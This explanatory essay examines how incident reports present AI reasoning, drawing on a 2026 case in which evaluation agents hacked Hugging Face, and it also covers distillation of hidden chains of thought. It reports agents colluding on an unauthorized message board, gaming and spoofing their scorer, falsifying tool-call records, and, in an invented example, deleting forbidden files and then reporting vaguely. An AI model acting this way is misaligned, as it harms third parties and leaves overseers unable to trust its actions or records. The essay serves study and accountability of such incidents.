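# How AI incident reports quote, redact and paraphrase a model's reasoning

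## What a reasoning trace is and who gets to see it

Before answering or acting, many current AI models write text in which they restate the problem, try an approach, check the result and perhaps start again. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, or more loosely the reasoning trace. It is in ordinary language, and the model generates it the same way it generates the answer. The blog post *What is reasoning* shows this with gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. The model writes a marker that opens an "analysis" channel, then its reasoning, then further markers and the answer. A simple program sorts the reasoning into a separate stream. The raw chain of thought is the reasoning text before anyone has shortened or reworded it.

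When an AI system causes harm or acts outside its authorization, its chain of thought is often the best evidence of why it did so. The developer or an outside group may then publish an incident report on the event. These reports typically quote a little of the reasoning, paraphrase some of it and omit the rest.

### One run, written out

An agent is a model connected to tools that let it act. The model only produces text, so to act it writes a request in a fixed format (a tool call), the surrounding software carries it out, and the result comes back to the model as more text. Suppose a company asks an agent to free 10 GB on a full server and allows it to delete files only in the temporary folder.

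| Step | Reasoning | Action | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Disk nearly full. See what tmp has first." | Tool call: measure the temporary folder | 2 GB |
| 2 | "tmp only gives 2, need 10. Backups folder is 40. I was told tmp only, but nobody opened these since March. Delete the oldest, should be fine." | Tool call: delete the oldest file in the backups folder | 12 GB freed |
| 3 | "Target met. Keep the answer short." | Answer to the user: "Done. I removed old files and freed 12 GB." | |

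The whole table is a transcript, the record of one agent run with its reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools returned. Real transcripts are far longer and can run to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words).

Each column is evidence for something different. The tool call in step 2 shows that the agent deleted a file it had no permission to touch. The answer in step 3 is true, but the company would learn almost nothing from it. Only the reasoning in step 2 helps show whether the agent overlooked the rule or knowingly broke it, and those two problems need different fixes. This assumes that the written reasoning reflects what produced the behavior, a property researchers call faithfulness. Messages between agents can look a lot like reasoning, but they belong in the action column because an agent writes them for a reader.

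### The July 2026 incident

The best-documented real case took place at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws, on tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work in isolation. The fullest account of their behavior is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Many agents, usually ones whose task was impossible as set, looked for ways to cheat the program that scored them. In the process they came across one another and built an unauthorized message board. About 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models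 and datasets, mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. It attributes most of the compromise to an internal research model that was never meant for release, and also names GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on the market. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes one of the earlier signs, an alert on 27 June that responders traced to agents using an improvised message board. On-call staff then decided that the evaluation could continue.

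### From full transcript to silence

A report on the invented server run could present the reasoning from step 2 in any of six forms. The table starts with the form that lets readers check the most.

| Form | Step 2 in that form | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | All three rows of the run, complete | The wording, its context, and whether the actions fit the reasoning |
| Verbatim snippet | "I was told tmp only, but nobody opened these since March. Delete the oldest, should be fine." | The wording of this passage |
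| Snippet with cuts | "I was told tmp only ... Delete the oldest" | The wording that is left, and the fact that something is missing |
| Marked paraphrase | {My instructions cover only the temporary folder, but the backups seem unused, so I will delete the oldest one.} | That these are someone else's words for a specific passage |
| Unmarked narration | The agent reasoned that the backups were no longer in use. | Nothing; the reader has the author's word for it |
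| Silence | The agent deleted a backup file. | Nothing about the reasoning |

The narration in the fifth row is accurate but omits the agent's acknowledgment of the rule. A reader who had only the narration could not know that the agent had acknowledged it.

Together, the two reports on the Hugging Face incident contain real examples of every form except the first form, which the investigators saw but the public did not. METR describes a set of about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. OpenAI attested that nothing in them had been redacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction.

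Even a full transcript can be wrong. Most of these were missing a little activity, and at least 96 contained tool calls that the agents had falsified while testing ways to deceive the scorer. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the output column shows "SPOOFTEST". The falsifications METR found were small and easy to spot, but it could not exclude subtler ones. The agents made little effort to falsify their recorded reasoning. A full transcript is valuable mainly because a reader can check the reasoning against the actions, and that check is less reliable if the agent can tamper with the record of its actions.

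METR quotes some snippets verbatim, such as this line from the agent that handed out much of the work on the message board: "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts." The clipped grammar is the model's own. Other snippets have cuts, such as this one from another agent discovering the board: "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board ... We've found other agents!" Readers can't tell from the quotation how much text the three dots replace. METR also uses square brackets inside quotations to replace words or phrases, and bolds some words for emphasis, noting that the bold is its own.

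METR's report paraphrases some of the model's reasoning because OpenAI limited verbatim snippets to thirty. The investigators put reworded passages in curly braces, as in {The fetched paths of other users are in the cache. This is important.} Where they were unsure what the model had meant, they put the doubtful part of the paraphrase in angle brackets. This helps readers distinguish deliberate rewording from guesses at the meaning.

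OpenAI's technical report contains examples of unmarked narration. In its account of an episode in May, an agent that had failed to find a file elsewhere tried Hugging Face's site next, "because it reasoned that Hugging Face was the potential origin" of its task. That may be a close paraphrase of one sentence in the transcript, someone's impression of a long passage, or an inference from what the agent did next. METR also narrates, for instance when it writes that agents "realized this activity was out of scope and unethical", but there it refers the reader to excerpts of the agents' reasoning later in the report, which make the narration much easier to trust.

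Reports can leave out material with or without marking the gap. OpenAI's account of how agents gained administrator access to an internal system on 26 June lists their actions step by step but includes none of their reasoning. A reader cannot tell whether the reasoning was dull, sensitive or irrelevant. METR, by contrast, prints a bracketed note where OpenAI removed some context about how the research model was trained and used. A redaction is any removal or replacement of material before publication, marked or not, so the term covers both this removal and the replacement of a word inside a quotation. Readers learn slightly more from a marked gap, which at least shows that there was something to remove.

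This order ranks the forms by how far a reader can check them, not by how useful they are. A reader may learn more from a well-chosen paraphrase than from a million tokens of unsorted transcript. Even the investigators, who had the full text, found reasoning snippets hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding context, which is a reason for some caution about any short quotation, even a verbatim one.

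### Who can read the raw text

Users of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have the freest access to raw reasoning. The model generates the text on the user's own machine or on that of a company the user has chosen to run it. OpenAI treats its open-weight and hosted models differently. Its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks companies that serve its open-weight model through a standard chat interface to return the raw chain of thought with each response unless the request excludes it, and adds that OpenAI's own hosted models will not offer this for now.

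Users of closed models, which run only on the servers of the developer or its partners, usually see a reasoning summary instead of the chain of thought. The summary is a shortened account of that reasoning, usually written by a second model. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024), the post that introduced OpenAI's o1 models, announced that users would see a model-generated summary instead of the raw chain of thought. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning.

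That is now normal at the three big American developers. OpenAI does not expose raw reasoning tokens, according to its developer guide, which already covers GPT-6.2 Astra. Programmers can get a summary only by asking for one in the request, and for the latest models they may first have to verify their organization's identity. Google's programming interface likewise provides summaries of its Gemini models' thoughts when a programmer turns that option on, but never the thoughts themselves.

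Anthropic's *Thinking*, the equivalent guide for its Claude models, is the most explicit of the three. No setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can instead receive a summary written by a different model. On the newer models the summary is off by default, so a developer who changes nothing receives an empty field. Users can't reliably get around this by asking, because some Claude models may refuse to set out their internal reasoning in the answer. The refusal carries the label "reasoning_extraction".

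AWS, Amazon's cloud service, also sells access to Claude and has documented looser rules for older models. According to its *Extended thinking*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking to every customer, and customers who wanted the same from the Claude 4 models could ask their account team. So at least some businesses have had a way to get the raw text by private arrangement. It is unclear whether anything similar exists for the latest models.

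Anthropic, OpenAI and Google bill customers for the full chain of thought, even though customers can read only a summary. Customers often also hold an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which only the developer can decrypt. Anthropic sends this copy with each block of thinking, and the customer returns it unchanged with the next request so that the model can pick up its earlier thinking. OpenAI does much the same for customers who do not let it store their conversations, and Google has an equivalent called thought signatures.

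This matters when something goes wrong outside the laboratory. If the agent on the invented server had run on a closed model, the company that lost its backup would have its own log of the tool calls, a summary of the reasoning if it had asked for one, and an encrypted block that it could not open. Of the six forms, a summary is closest to the marked paraphrase, because the reader knows the words are not the original ones. But a summary also condenses, and it is written by a model set up to describe reasoning in general, with no investigator deciding which sentence matters. The company would have to ask the developer to find out whether the summary had left out the line about having been told "tmp only".

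A developer's staff can read the raw text if they have access to the relevant logs. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI's own researchers searched the company's records and assembled the sets of transcripts.

Outside evaluators read raw reasoning by invitation. The three investigators from METR and Redwood worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits. They could not search OpenAI's systems, but they could ask for more data, which OpenAI supplied on several occasions. They first received a selection of about 285 transcripts and got the full 1,300 only on the third visit. They could not question the research model that had driven the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. METR reports that, within those limits, they had unusually generous access to the raw text. They had much less freedom to publish it. The two sides had agreed at the outset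 that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but that OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public.

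## Why developers withhold reasoning

In a footnote, METR attributes the limit of thirty verbatim snippets to "IP reasons", meaning intellectual property, but does not explain how a competitor could benefit from more. Developers have explained at more length why they hide reasoning from their customers, and they seem to worry most that a rival will train its own model on the text. That is a good reason to keep thousands of transcripts private, but it does little to justify limiting a report to a few hundred words of quotation. Transcripts also contain passwords, private data and test answers, which are often better reasons for cutting a particular line.

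### OpenAI's reasons in 2024

When OpenAI introduced o1, it argued that a hidden chain of thought would be useful for monitoring, for example to look for signs that the model was manipulating a user. This works only if the model is free to write its reasoning unaltered, so OpenAI said it could not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies or suit users' preferences. But an untrained chain of thought will sometimes contain things a company does not want the public to see, and OpenAI did not want to show users "an unaligned chain of thought".

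OpenAI made this argument without citing an experiment. The argument explains fairly well why a chat product would show summaries, but it is much less relevant to incident reports, which people read specifically to see the unaligned reasoning. It may still apply indirectly, because a developer that expects newspapers to quote its models' worst sentences has some incentive to train the models to write better-looking ones, which would make the reasoning useless as evidence.

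The post mentions competitive advantage without elaborating. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Willison took this to mean that OpenAI did not want other models trained on reasoning it had paid to develop, and he was unhappy with the decision. OpenAI conceded that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages and said it would partly make up for them by teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas in its answer.

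The same post also shows o1-preview's chain of thought on several difficult problems, so OpenAI was willing from the first day to publish a few traces it had chosen. It presumably thought any risk of copying depended on how many traces got out or on who picked them.

### How one model learns from another's reasoning

Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as transferring a stronger model's capabilities through supervised learning, or learning from worked examples. Leading developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission.

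With reasoning traces, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The copier collects problems, preferably hard ones from a range of subjects.
2. The teacher works through each problem, and the copier saves the reasoning together with the answer.
3. The copier discards examples that have wrong answers or garbled text, or that nearly duplicate others.
4. The student is given a problem and the first part of the teacher's text, and predicts the next token. The training program compares the prediction with the token the teacher actually wrote and adjusts the student's parameters to make that token more probable. It does this for every token of every example.
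5. Often the student then practices on new problems, and the training program reinforces whatever led to correct answers (reinforcement learning).

For a problem x and a teacher's text of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, step 4 minimizes

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}), summed over t = 1 to T,

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. The important quantity here is T. Suppose the answer to a competition problem is 204. A copier who has only the answer has a token or two to train on, and the student learns that the answer is 204 but not how to get there. With the full trace there may be 5,000 tokens, including the false starts and the checks. Those habits can carry over to problems outside the training set. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, likewise calls traces especially valuable as training data because they can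 contain information that the final answer leaves out.

Reported cases of copying follow these steps. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese company Alibaba got Anthropic's model Claude to write out its reasoning before each answer, then saved the results and converted them into fine-tuning data for its own Qwen models. Another Chinese developer, Zhipu, also used Claude for step 3, to clean up the reasoning it had collected.

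### How much reasoning a copier needs

Someone copying a model's reasoning may need surprisingly few examples. *s1* (2025), a project to build a reasoning model cheaply, used 1,000. Two other projects from early 2025 are usually reported to have used about 800 (LIMO) and about 800,000 (the small models that the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled from its R1 model). *RECAST* (2026) credits s1 and LIMO with showing that carefully chosen traces, along with more computation when the model answers, can produce strong small reasoning models. The 2025 survey mentions a 32-billion-parameter model that was trained on a curated set of a top model's outputs and then solved competition mathematics nearly as well as the top model.

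These small numbers are slightly misleading. The s1 researchers selected their 1,000 examples from 59,000, so a copier needs a much larger set to choose from. The student models were also already capable, and competition mathematics is a narrow test. These results don't show that a thousand traces are enough to copy everything a frontier model can do.

OpenAI tested how much hiding a model's reasoning hinders someone trying to copy the model. It trained two copies of the same student model, one on what users normally see (answers, reasoning summaries and tool interactions) and the other on the teacher model's exact reasoning. According to the Spanish news site Okdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the student trained on the exact reasoning usually did better after the first round of fine-tuning. After further training, it was ahead only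 when both students could use the most computation tested, and the student trained on summaries did better with less. A wire report in Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, also says that the advantage persisted at higher computing budgets, and specifies that the tests were cybersecurity benchmarks. OpenAI concluded that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of offensive cyber skills. That seems fair, but the same results suggest that a copier can still learn a lot from summaries.

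*Reason Wide, Not Deep* (2026) supports the same conclusion, though it tested something slightly different. It distilled records of a model's work into a written "skill", a set of instructions for a model to follow, without changing any model's parameters. Skills made from records without reasoning closed between 55% and more than 100% of the performance gap between the model working without reasoning and the same model working with it. Adding the reasoning to the records helped on some tasks and hurt on others, but some of those differences may be noise because the researchers made each skill only once.

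A copier could also give a model the answer and ask it to reconstruct the missing reasoning, but this works poorly, at least in mathematics. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared training on reasoning written with and without the answer in view, keeping everything else the same. The student model trained on reasoning written with the answer in view scored 16.2 points lower on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. Most of the harm came from chains that stated the known answer early instead of deriving it, and an instruction to derive the answer first recovered about two-thirds of the loss. Developers therefore have some reason to withhold the original reasoning, since it is more useful for training than a plausible reconstruction.

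### The campaigns of 2026

Developers also say that rivals are going to great lengths to get it. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek's share was only about 150,000, but it included requests for Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished response. That is reasoning written with the answer in view, so it was probably worth less than the real thing. Anthropic's September report describes campaigns that had become much larger:

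| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Several of these campaigns specifically targeted Claude's chain of thought. One of Anthropic's responses was to have Claude summarize its internal reasoning before responding, so that stolen transcripts are less useful for training.

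OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated 30 September, also describes an effort to extract the hidden chain of thought, which it calls protected reasoning. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* adds that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and linked the core group to people associated with Moonshot. Google has complained of a single campaign of over 100,000 requests against its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) supports the companies' complaints, naming six firms and listing the extraction of reasoning among their tactics.

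There are reasons to be cautious about the numbers. The attributions rest largely on account records and traffic data that only the companies hold. The companies also have a commercial interest in the subject, and Anthropic cites the campaigns as support for American controls on chip exports. An exchange is a request and a reply, and it need not contain any reasoning. It seems well supported that large-scale extraction attempts happen, but it is less clear how much the copiers gained from them.

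Developers also argue that distillation is a safety risk. A student model can learn its teacher's abilities without learning to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic says that in its own research, a model distilled from a frontier model could help achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the training exchanges contained little about those subjects. If that is right, leaked reasoning could endanger the public as well as reduce the developer's profits.

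### Thirty snippets as a training set

None of this settles how much a short excerpt matters, so the table estimates it. The seven verbatim snippets in the running text of METR's core takeaways total about 150 words, an average of about 21 each. The table's other figures are assumptions, except for the 1,000 examples of s1 and the usual figure for LIMO. The last column stretches every assumption in favor of the view that snippets are dangerous.

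| | Central estimate | Stretched estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Words per snippet | 21 | 100 |
| Words in thirty snippets | 640 | 3,000 |
| Tokens, at 1.5 per word | 960 | 4,500 |
| Examples in a small training set | 1,000 (s1) | 800 (LIMO) |
| Tokens of reasoning per example | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens in the training set | 5 million | 800,000 |
| Snippets as a share of the training set | 0.02% | 0.6% |

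On the central estimate, someone trying to copy the model would need the snippets from about 5,000 such reports to match the size of the smallest training sets known to work. This understates the difficulty, because the snippets come from different agents at different moments and most lack the problem, the preceding steps and the result, so they are not training examples in the sense of step 2 above.

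Raising the limit from thirty snippets to a hundred would also make no difference to copying. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim snippets. At the same average length, these would total about 3,200 tokens, or 0.06% of the central training set. Automated attacks posed a much bigger risk of leaks. In OpenAI's own tests, they recovered reasoning from an earlier request to GPT-6 Astra 54% of the time on average, before stronger safeguards in GPT-6.2 Astra reduced the rate to 0.2%.

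The copying argument is strong for the full set of transcripts, still reasonable for a few dozen complete ones, and negligible for short excerpts. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, more than the number of examples in s1, and METR describes each as extremely long. If each contained 100,000 tokens of reasoning, which is only a guess, the set would hold 130 million tokens, or 26 times the central training set. A rival would have to remove a lot of cheating, but the rest would show agents working on hard cybersecurity problems for days, and the rival has no other way to get the internal research model's reasoning.

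### What one sentence can give away

A developer could reply that this arithmetic measures the wrong thing, since a rival can learn from reading a sentence, without training a model on it. If the agent on the invented server had written "I have used 3 of my 40 million tokens", a rival would learn from that one sentence how long the developer lets its agents run. Other sentences might reveal how a scorer works, what tasks the model was trained on, or the name of an internal system.

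In METR's report, a short snippet of reasoning led to a hypothesis about training. One agent's reasoning about whether to manipulate the record of its actions included the words "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged? Yes transcript." METR wondered why the agents made so little effort to falsify their reasoning. One of its guesses is that they had learned during reinforcement learning not to worry about scorers reading their chains of thought, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on those. METR already knew about that policy, and it isn't sure of this or its other explanations. But researchers at a rival company who have trained similar models might guess better.

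The wording of the snippets can also reveal information, since their clipped grammar might suggest to a rival that training had rewarded brevity. Someone trying to extract hidden reasoning could compare it with published excerpts to check whether what they extracted looks genuine. Nobody has publicly shown that a competitor gained anything in these ways, but a competitor that had would probably keep it private.

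Developers may also worry about setting a precedent. After one developer allows thirty snippets, the next investigator will ask for sixty, and rivals can collect the excerpts from every report. The collection would grow far too slowly to be useful for training. The more serious worry is that rivals could combine clues, since a budget in one report and a training detail in another may reveal more together than apart. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that trade secret protection requires reasonable efforts at secrecy, and suggests that full nonpublic reasoning chains would make a stronger case for protection than ordinary outputs. A company that hopes to make that case has a reason to be careful about publishing them.

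This reply is right about single sentences, but it does not justify limiting their number. The harm depends on what a snippet reveals, such as a token budget, rather than on how many are published. Paraphrasing would not help much either, because a paraphrase that mentioned the 40 million tokens would still reveal the figure. It would hide the model's style, but a rival can probably learn that from the thirty snippets OpenAI did allow. A limit does help the developer by being quick to apply when publication is a few days away and by avoiding an argument over every line. But OpenAI could redact other material too, so someone presumably had to read every line anyway.

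### Passwords, private data and test answers

The remaining reasons concern particular items in a transcript. The table sorts sensitive material by who could exploit it and gives the smallest redaction that would protect it. The last example is from the original run on the invented server, and the others are imagined additions to that run.

| Material | Example | Who could exploit it | Smallest cut |
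|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods, budgets and infrastructure | "I have used 3 of my 40 million tokens" | Competitors | Remove the number |
| Live credentials | The password to the backup server | Anyone, until the company changes it | Replace the password with a label |
| Attack details | The command that got around a lock on the backups folder | Criminals with similar targets | Describe the step and leave out the command |
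| Third-party data | A customer's name in a deleted file | Anyone who wants to deceive or embarrass the customer | Replace the name with "a customer" |
| Test content | The answer key, if the run had been a test | Developers and models that take the test later | Leave out the task and the answer |
| Damaging admissions | "I was told tmp only" | Lawyers, journalists and regulators | None that preserves the evidence |

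There is very strong evidence that incident transcripts contain live credentials and usable attack methods. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent found working credentials exposed on the internet and shared them with the others on a message board the agents had built on Artifactory, the internal package repository. The agents later obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory. Publishing such details immediately would invite a second attack. But most of them remain usable only briefly, because a company can cancel a password in minutes and fix a flaw in days or weeks. METR described the attack stage by stage without publishing any working credentials.

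Disclosing attack details is sometimes better than keeping them secret. Anthropic's September report lists internet domains and network addresses that malicious operators used, so that others can recognize them. In a case involving fraudulent dating apps, the company gave the more sensitive details directly to Apple and Google. A developer could handle incident transcripts the same way, giving the exact method to the people who have to fix the flaw and a description to everyone else.

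Developers have a strong reason to redact third-party data because they have no right to waive other people's privacy. During the attack, agents got Hugging Face's server to return data unrelated to their requests, and some of it may have belonged to Hugging Face's customers. The agents also used computing space rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal, whom METR does not name. Everyday transcripts can also contain a lot of private data. Anthropic found the names, email addresses and company data of hundreds of people in sessions that Chinese developers had passed on to Claude. But protecting this data justifies only small cuts, because an editor can usually replace a name without changing what a passage shows about the model's reasoning, and most of the private data will be in the tool outputs rather than in the reasoning.

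Developers also have good reason to protect test content, as the incident helps show. Agents in ExploitGym had to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves a successful break-in. Within hours they had worked out how the test generated its flags and could produce the right one for any task. A full transcript would reveal that method to any later model that trained on it or found it online. This is a realistic worry, because the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and planned their cheating around how they understood its description of the scorer. They feared a check that OpenAI had not implemented, but that mistaken belief shaped much of what they did. The designers might be able to repair the flags by changing the secret value used to generate them, but replacing exposed tasks would be harder.

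Legal exposure and embarrassment are harder to assess as motives, because developers rarely admit to either. A line such as "I was told tmp only" would interest a lawyer for the company that lost its backup, and it can't be replaced with a harmless placeholder, as a password can, because the damaging words are the evidence. OpenAI has probably come closest of these companies to stating the concern openly, when it said in 2024 that it did not want to show users an unaligned chain of thought. METR discloses that OpenAI's feedback went beyond redactions, and that METR's edits in response included changes to emphasis and tone. It also says that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future affected some of its judgment calls, though it stands by its conclusions.

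OpenAI did, however, let through some very unflattering material. In one published snippet, an agent plans a "sanitized fake trajectory" to deceive the scorer, and METR's remark that agents knew the attack was unethical also stayed in. This counts against the suspicion that OpenAI had a general policy of citing intellectual property to hide embarrassing material. The suspicion is still hard to rule out for any particular cut, because "IP" is a broad enough label to cover both motives.

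## How the METR and Redwood report went from 1,300 transcripts to thirty quotations

METR's report leaves out most of the raw reasoning. Readers can trace how this happened because the investigators recorded the terms they worked under, the dates of OpenAI's comments and many of the individual cuts. OpenAI did not make all the decisions about what to leave out.

| Stage | Raw reasoning at this stage | Who chose what went further |
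|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's records | Runs of at least tens of thousands of agents | OpenAI staff, using keyword searches |
| Material for the investigators | About 1,300 transcripts | The investigators, with AI agents doing most of the searching |
| Private report to OpenAI | Over 100 snippets | The investigators, within OpenAI's limit |
| Public report | Thirty snippets, plus paraphrases | |

### From the logs to the notes

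OpenAI's staff began by searching their records for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domains or of the flaws the agents had exploited. They found about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more when the investigators asked for a broader set. Such a search can miss activity that the searchers don't already know about. On their second visit, the investigators sampled messages from the agents' message board and found 15 about the attack, but could trace only three of them to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the investigators' transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

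For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule, supplying every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the location of the main message board. The resulting 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, included some the investigators already had. This time they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 sampled messages. They also learned for the first time that agents had successfully falsified tool calls, one of the report's main findings, which they would have missed if they had relied on the earlier transcripts.

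The investigators could not have read all 1,300 transcripts in the six days they had. METR describes the transcripts as often many millions of tokens long. If they averaged 2 million tokens, which is only an assumption, the set would hold 2.6 billion, and three people reading full time would need about 19 years. The investigators used roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to run GPT-5.6 Sol on the transcripts, and the model picked out most of the passages that they then read themselves. OpenAI also raised their rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, at which the model could process 2.6 billion tokens in under seven minutes.

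The investigators did much of the writing off-site, without the transcripts, so they could then use only the passages they had recorded in their notes before leaving. After the first visit, OpenAI had to send their partial draft and supporting material to their own accounts. Some details were lost this way. METR paraphrases one agent's alarm at having confused other agents, but admits that it no longer knows which agent this was and that it failed to collect many similar passages. In another case, an agent decided to sacrifice its own run for an experiment, but METR could not confirm from its notes that the agent did so.

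### The terms

The two sides reached their agreement on 29 July, the day the first visit began. It limited the investigation to seven questions, including one about the agents' reasoning and how it changed during the incident. Six resembled questions METR had proposed in an earlier post about such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehavior. The agreement excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

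Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under investigation as 7 to 13 July. METR says OpenAI set the start at 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The main exception is the run OpenAI believed was the first to gain administrator access to the package repository. OpenAI supplied that run on request.

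METR took no payment apart from the credits. OpenAI had the right to redact anything non-public beyond the scope and terms of the work. The two sides tried to agree on how to describe each redaction, which is why the report has so many labeled gaps.

Raw reasoning is non-public information, so under these terms OpenAI could apparently have removed every line of it. METR does not say when OpenAI set the limit of thirty quotations or whether anyone negotiated over the number. OpenAI may have cut a longer list to thirty, or the investigators may have persuaded it to allow thirty when it would have preferred none.

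### Six drafts and four replies

The investigators sent OpenAI six drafts in three weeks and received comments on four dates.

| Drafts sent | OpenAI's reply | What the reply contained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August | 2 August | Feedback |
| 2 August (revised) and 7 August (expanded) | 12 August | Feedback and redactions |
| 13 August (revised) and 19 August (expanded) | 20 August | Feedback and redactions |
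| 21 August (revised) | 24 August | Redactions and final edits |

METR published on 26 August, at the same time as OpenAI. The dates don't suggest that OpenAI delayed the report much. Its slowest reply took five days, and most of the time between the first draft and publication went into two more visits and the rewriting that followed. But each visit added material for OpenAI to review, so redaction continued until two days before publication. That left little time to argue over cuts, and investigators could not go back to look for replacements for banned quotations.

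OpenAI reviewed the investigators' report, but the investigators did not see OpenAI's own report, which drew on their investigation, before it came out. According to Fortune, OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and METR's was 91.

### Which thirty

The investigators chose the thirty snippets themselves, picking the ones they considered most important. They say so only in a footnote about a snippet they left out. An agent called DAVJUL7 had just found a way to run one command while its transcript showed another, and it went on to consider whether this could fool the scorer. The investigators were too unsure of the snippet's meaning to paraphrase it, since a paraphrase would have implied more certainty than they had. They wrote instead that the agent "seemed to express uncertainty". Without the limit of thirty, they could have quoted the agent and let readers judge what it meant. The limit left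 out the most ambiguous evidence, for which readers most needed the exact wording.

In the report's opening account of the main findings, raw passages outnumber paraphrases by seven to three. The rest of the report has 44 paraphrases and 32 raw passages. Favoring raw passages at the start is a sensible use of a small allowance for direct quotation, since most people read only the beginning, but those readers will think that METR could quote more freely than it could.

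The allowance also didn't cover some passages whose exact wording matters a lot. METR lists six passages, all paraphrased, to show that agents wanted to help the "collective" of other agents. It also paraphrases the reasoning of the only agent it describes as refusing outright to join the attack. Readers who doubt that agents thought in terms of altruism, or who want to know exactly how one reasoned its way to refusing, have to rely on the investigators' wording.

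### The notation

METR explains most of its marks in footnotes. The examples below come from its report, except the last, which uses the invented server run.

| Mark | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | Raw reasoning | `"The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."` |
| Curly braces | Paraphrase | `{Trying to get generic capabilities could be useful for my peer community}` |
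| Angle brackets | Part of a paraphrase where METR was unsure what the agent meant | `{I'll tell the board that I <solved this problem>, this will help my peers}` |
| Square brackets | Words that replace the agent's own | `"They have [large remaining budget], can take over research."` |
| Three dots | A cut | `"Whoa! ... command was spoofed!"` |
| Bold | Emphasis that METR added | "I was told **tmp only**" |

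Braces and angle brackets work well because they are rare in ordinary prose, so readers notice them. Square brackets are harder to interpret because METR uses them to hide figures, conceal the names of outside companies, add words that make clipped sentences readable, and replace outbursts, as in "[Excitement]". Some of these changes protect OpenAI and others help the reader, but METR marks both kinds the same way.

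METR does not explain its ellipses. In the agents' messages, it puts them in square brackets where it removed something to protect intellectual property. In the reasoning, they usually have no brackets, and a reader can't tell whether METR shortened the passage or OpenAI objected to part of it. Readers can fill one gap because METR prints the same passage twice. The first version begins "...if exploit succeeds, task ends" and the second begins "In production if exploit succeeds, task ends". The missing words, "In production", might interest someone who wants to know whether the agent was thinking about a test or about real use.

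One passage combines raw and paraphrased text. An agent has discovered that someone changed a shared file against its instructions, and its reasoning begins:

`"Whoa critical {something changed at <particular time>!} Did someone overwrite our repo`

The passage continues in the same way for several more lines. By a simple count, ten of its 69 words are the agent's own. The rest is paraphrase, including four places where METR was unsure of the meaning or replaced a detail with something vaguer. METR opens quotation marks before "Whoa" and never closes them. The format is awkward to read, but unlike a full paraphrase, it preserves the agent's alarm in its own words and shows exactly where those words stop.

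### Counting the quotations

A reader who counts the quotations to check the limit will not get thirty. The count below covers the PDF edition. It treats each separately printed stretch of reasoning as one passage, even if it contains dots, and counts repeated passages once. It excludes the agents' messages to one another and the quotations in the report's opening diagram.

| Kind of passage | Number |
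|---|---|
| Raw, in quotation marks | 34 |
| Raw, without quotation marks | 5 |
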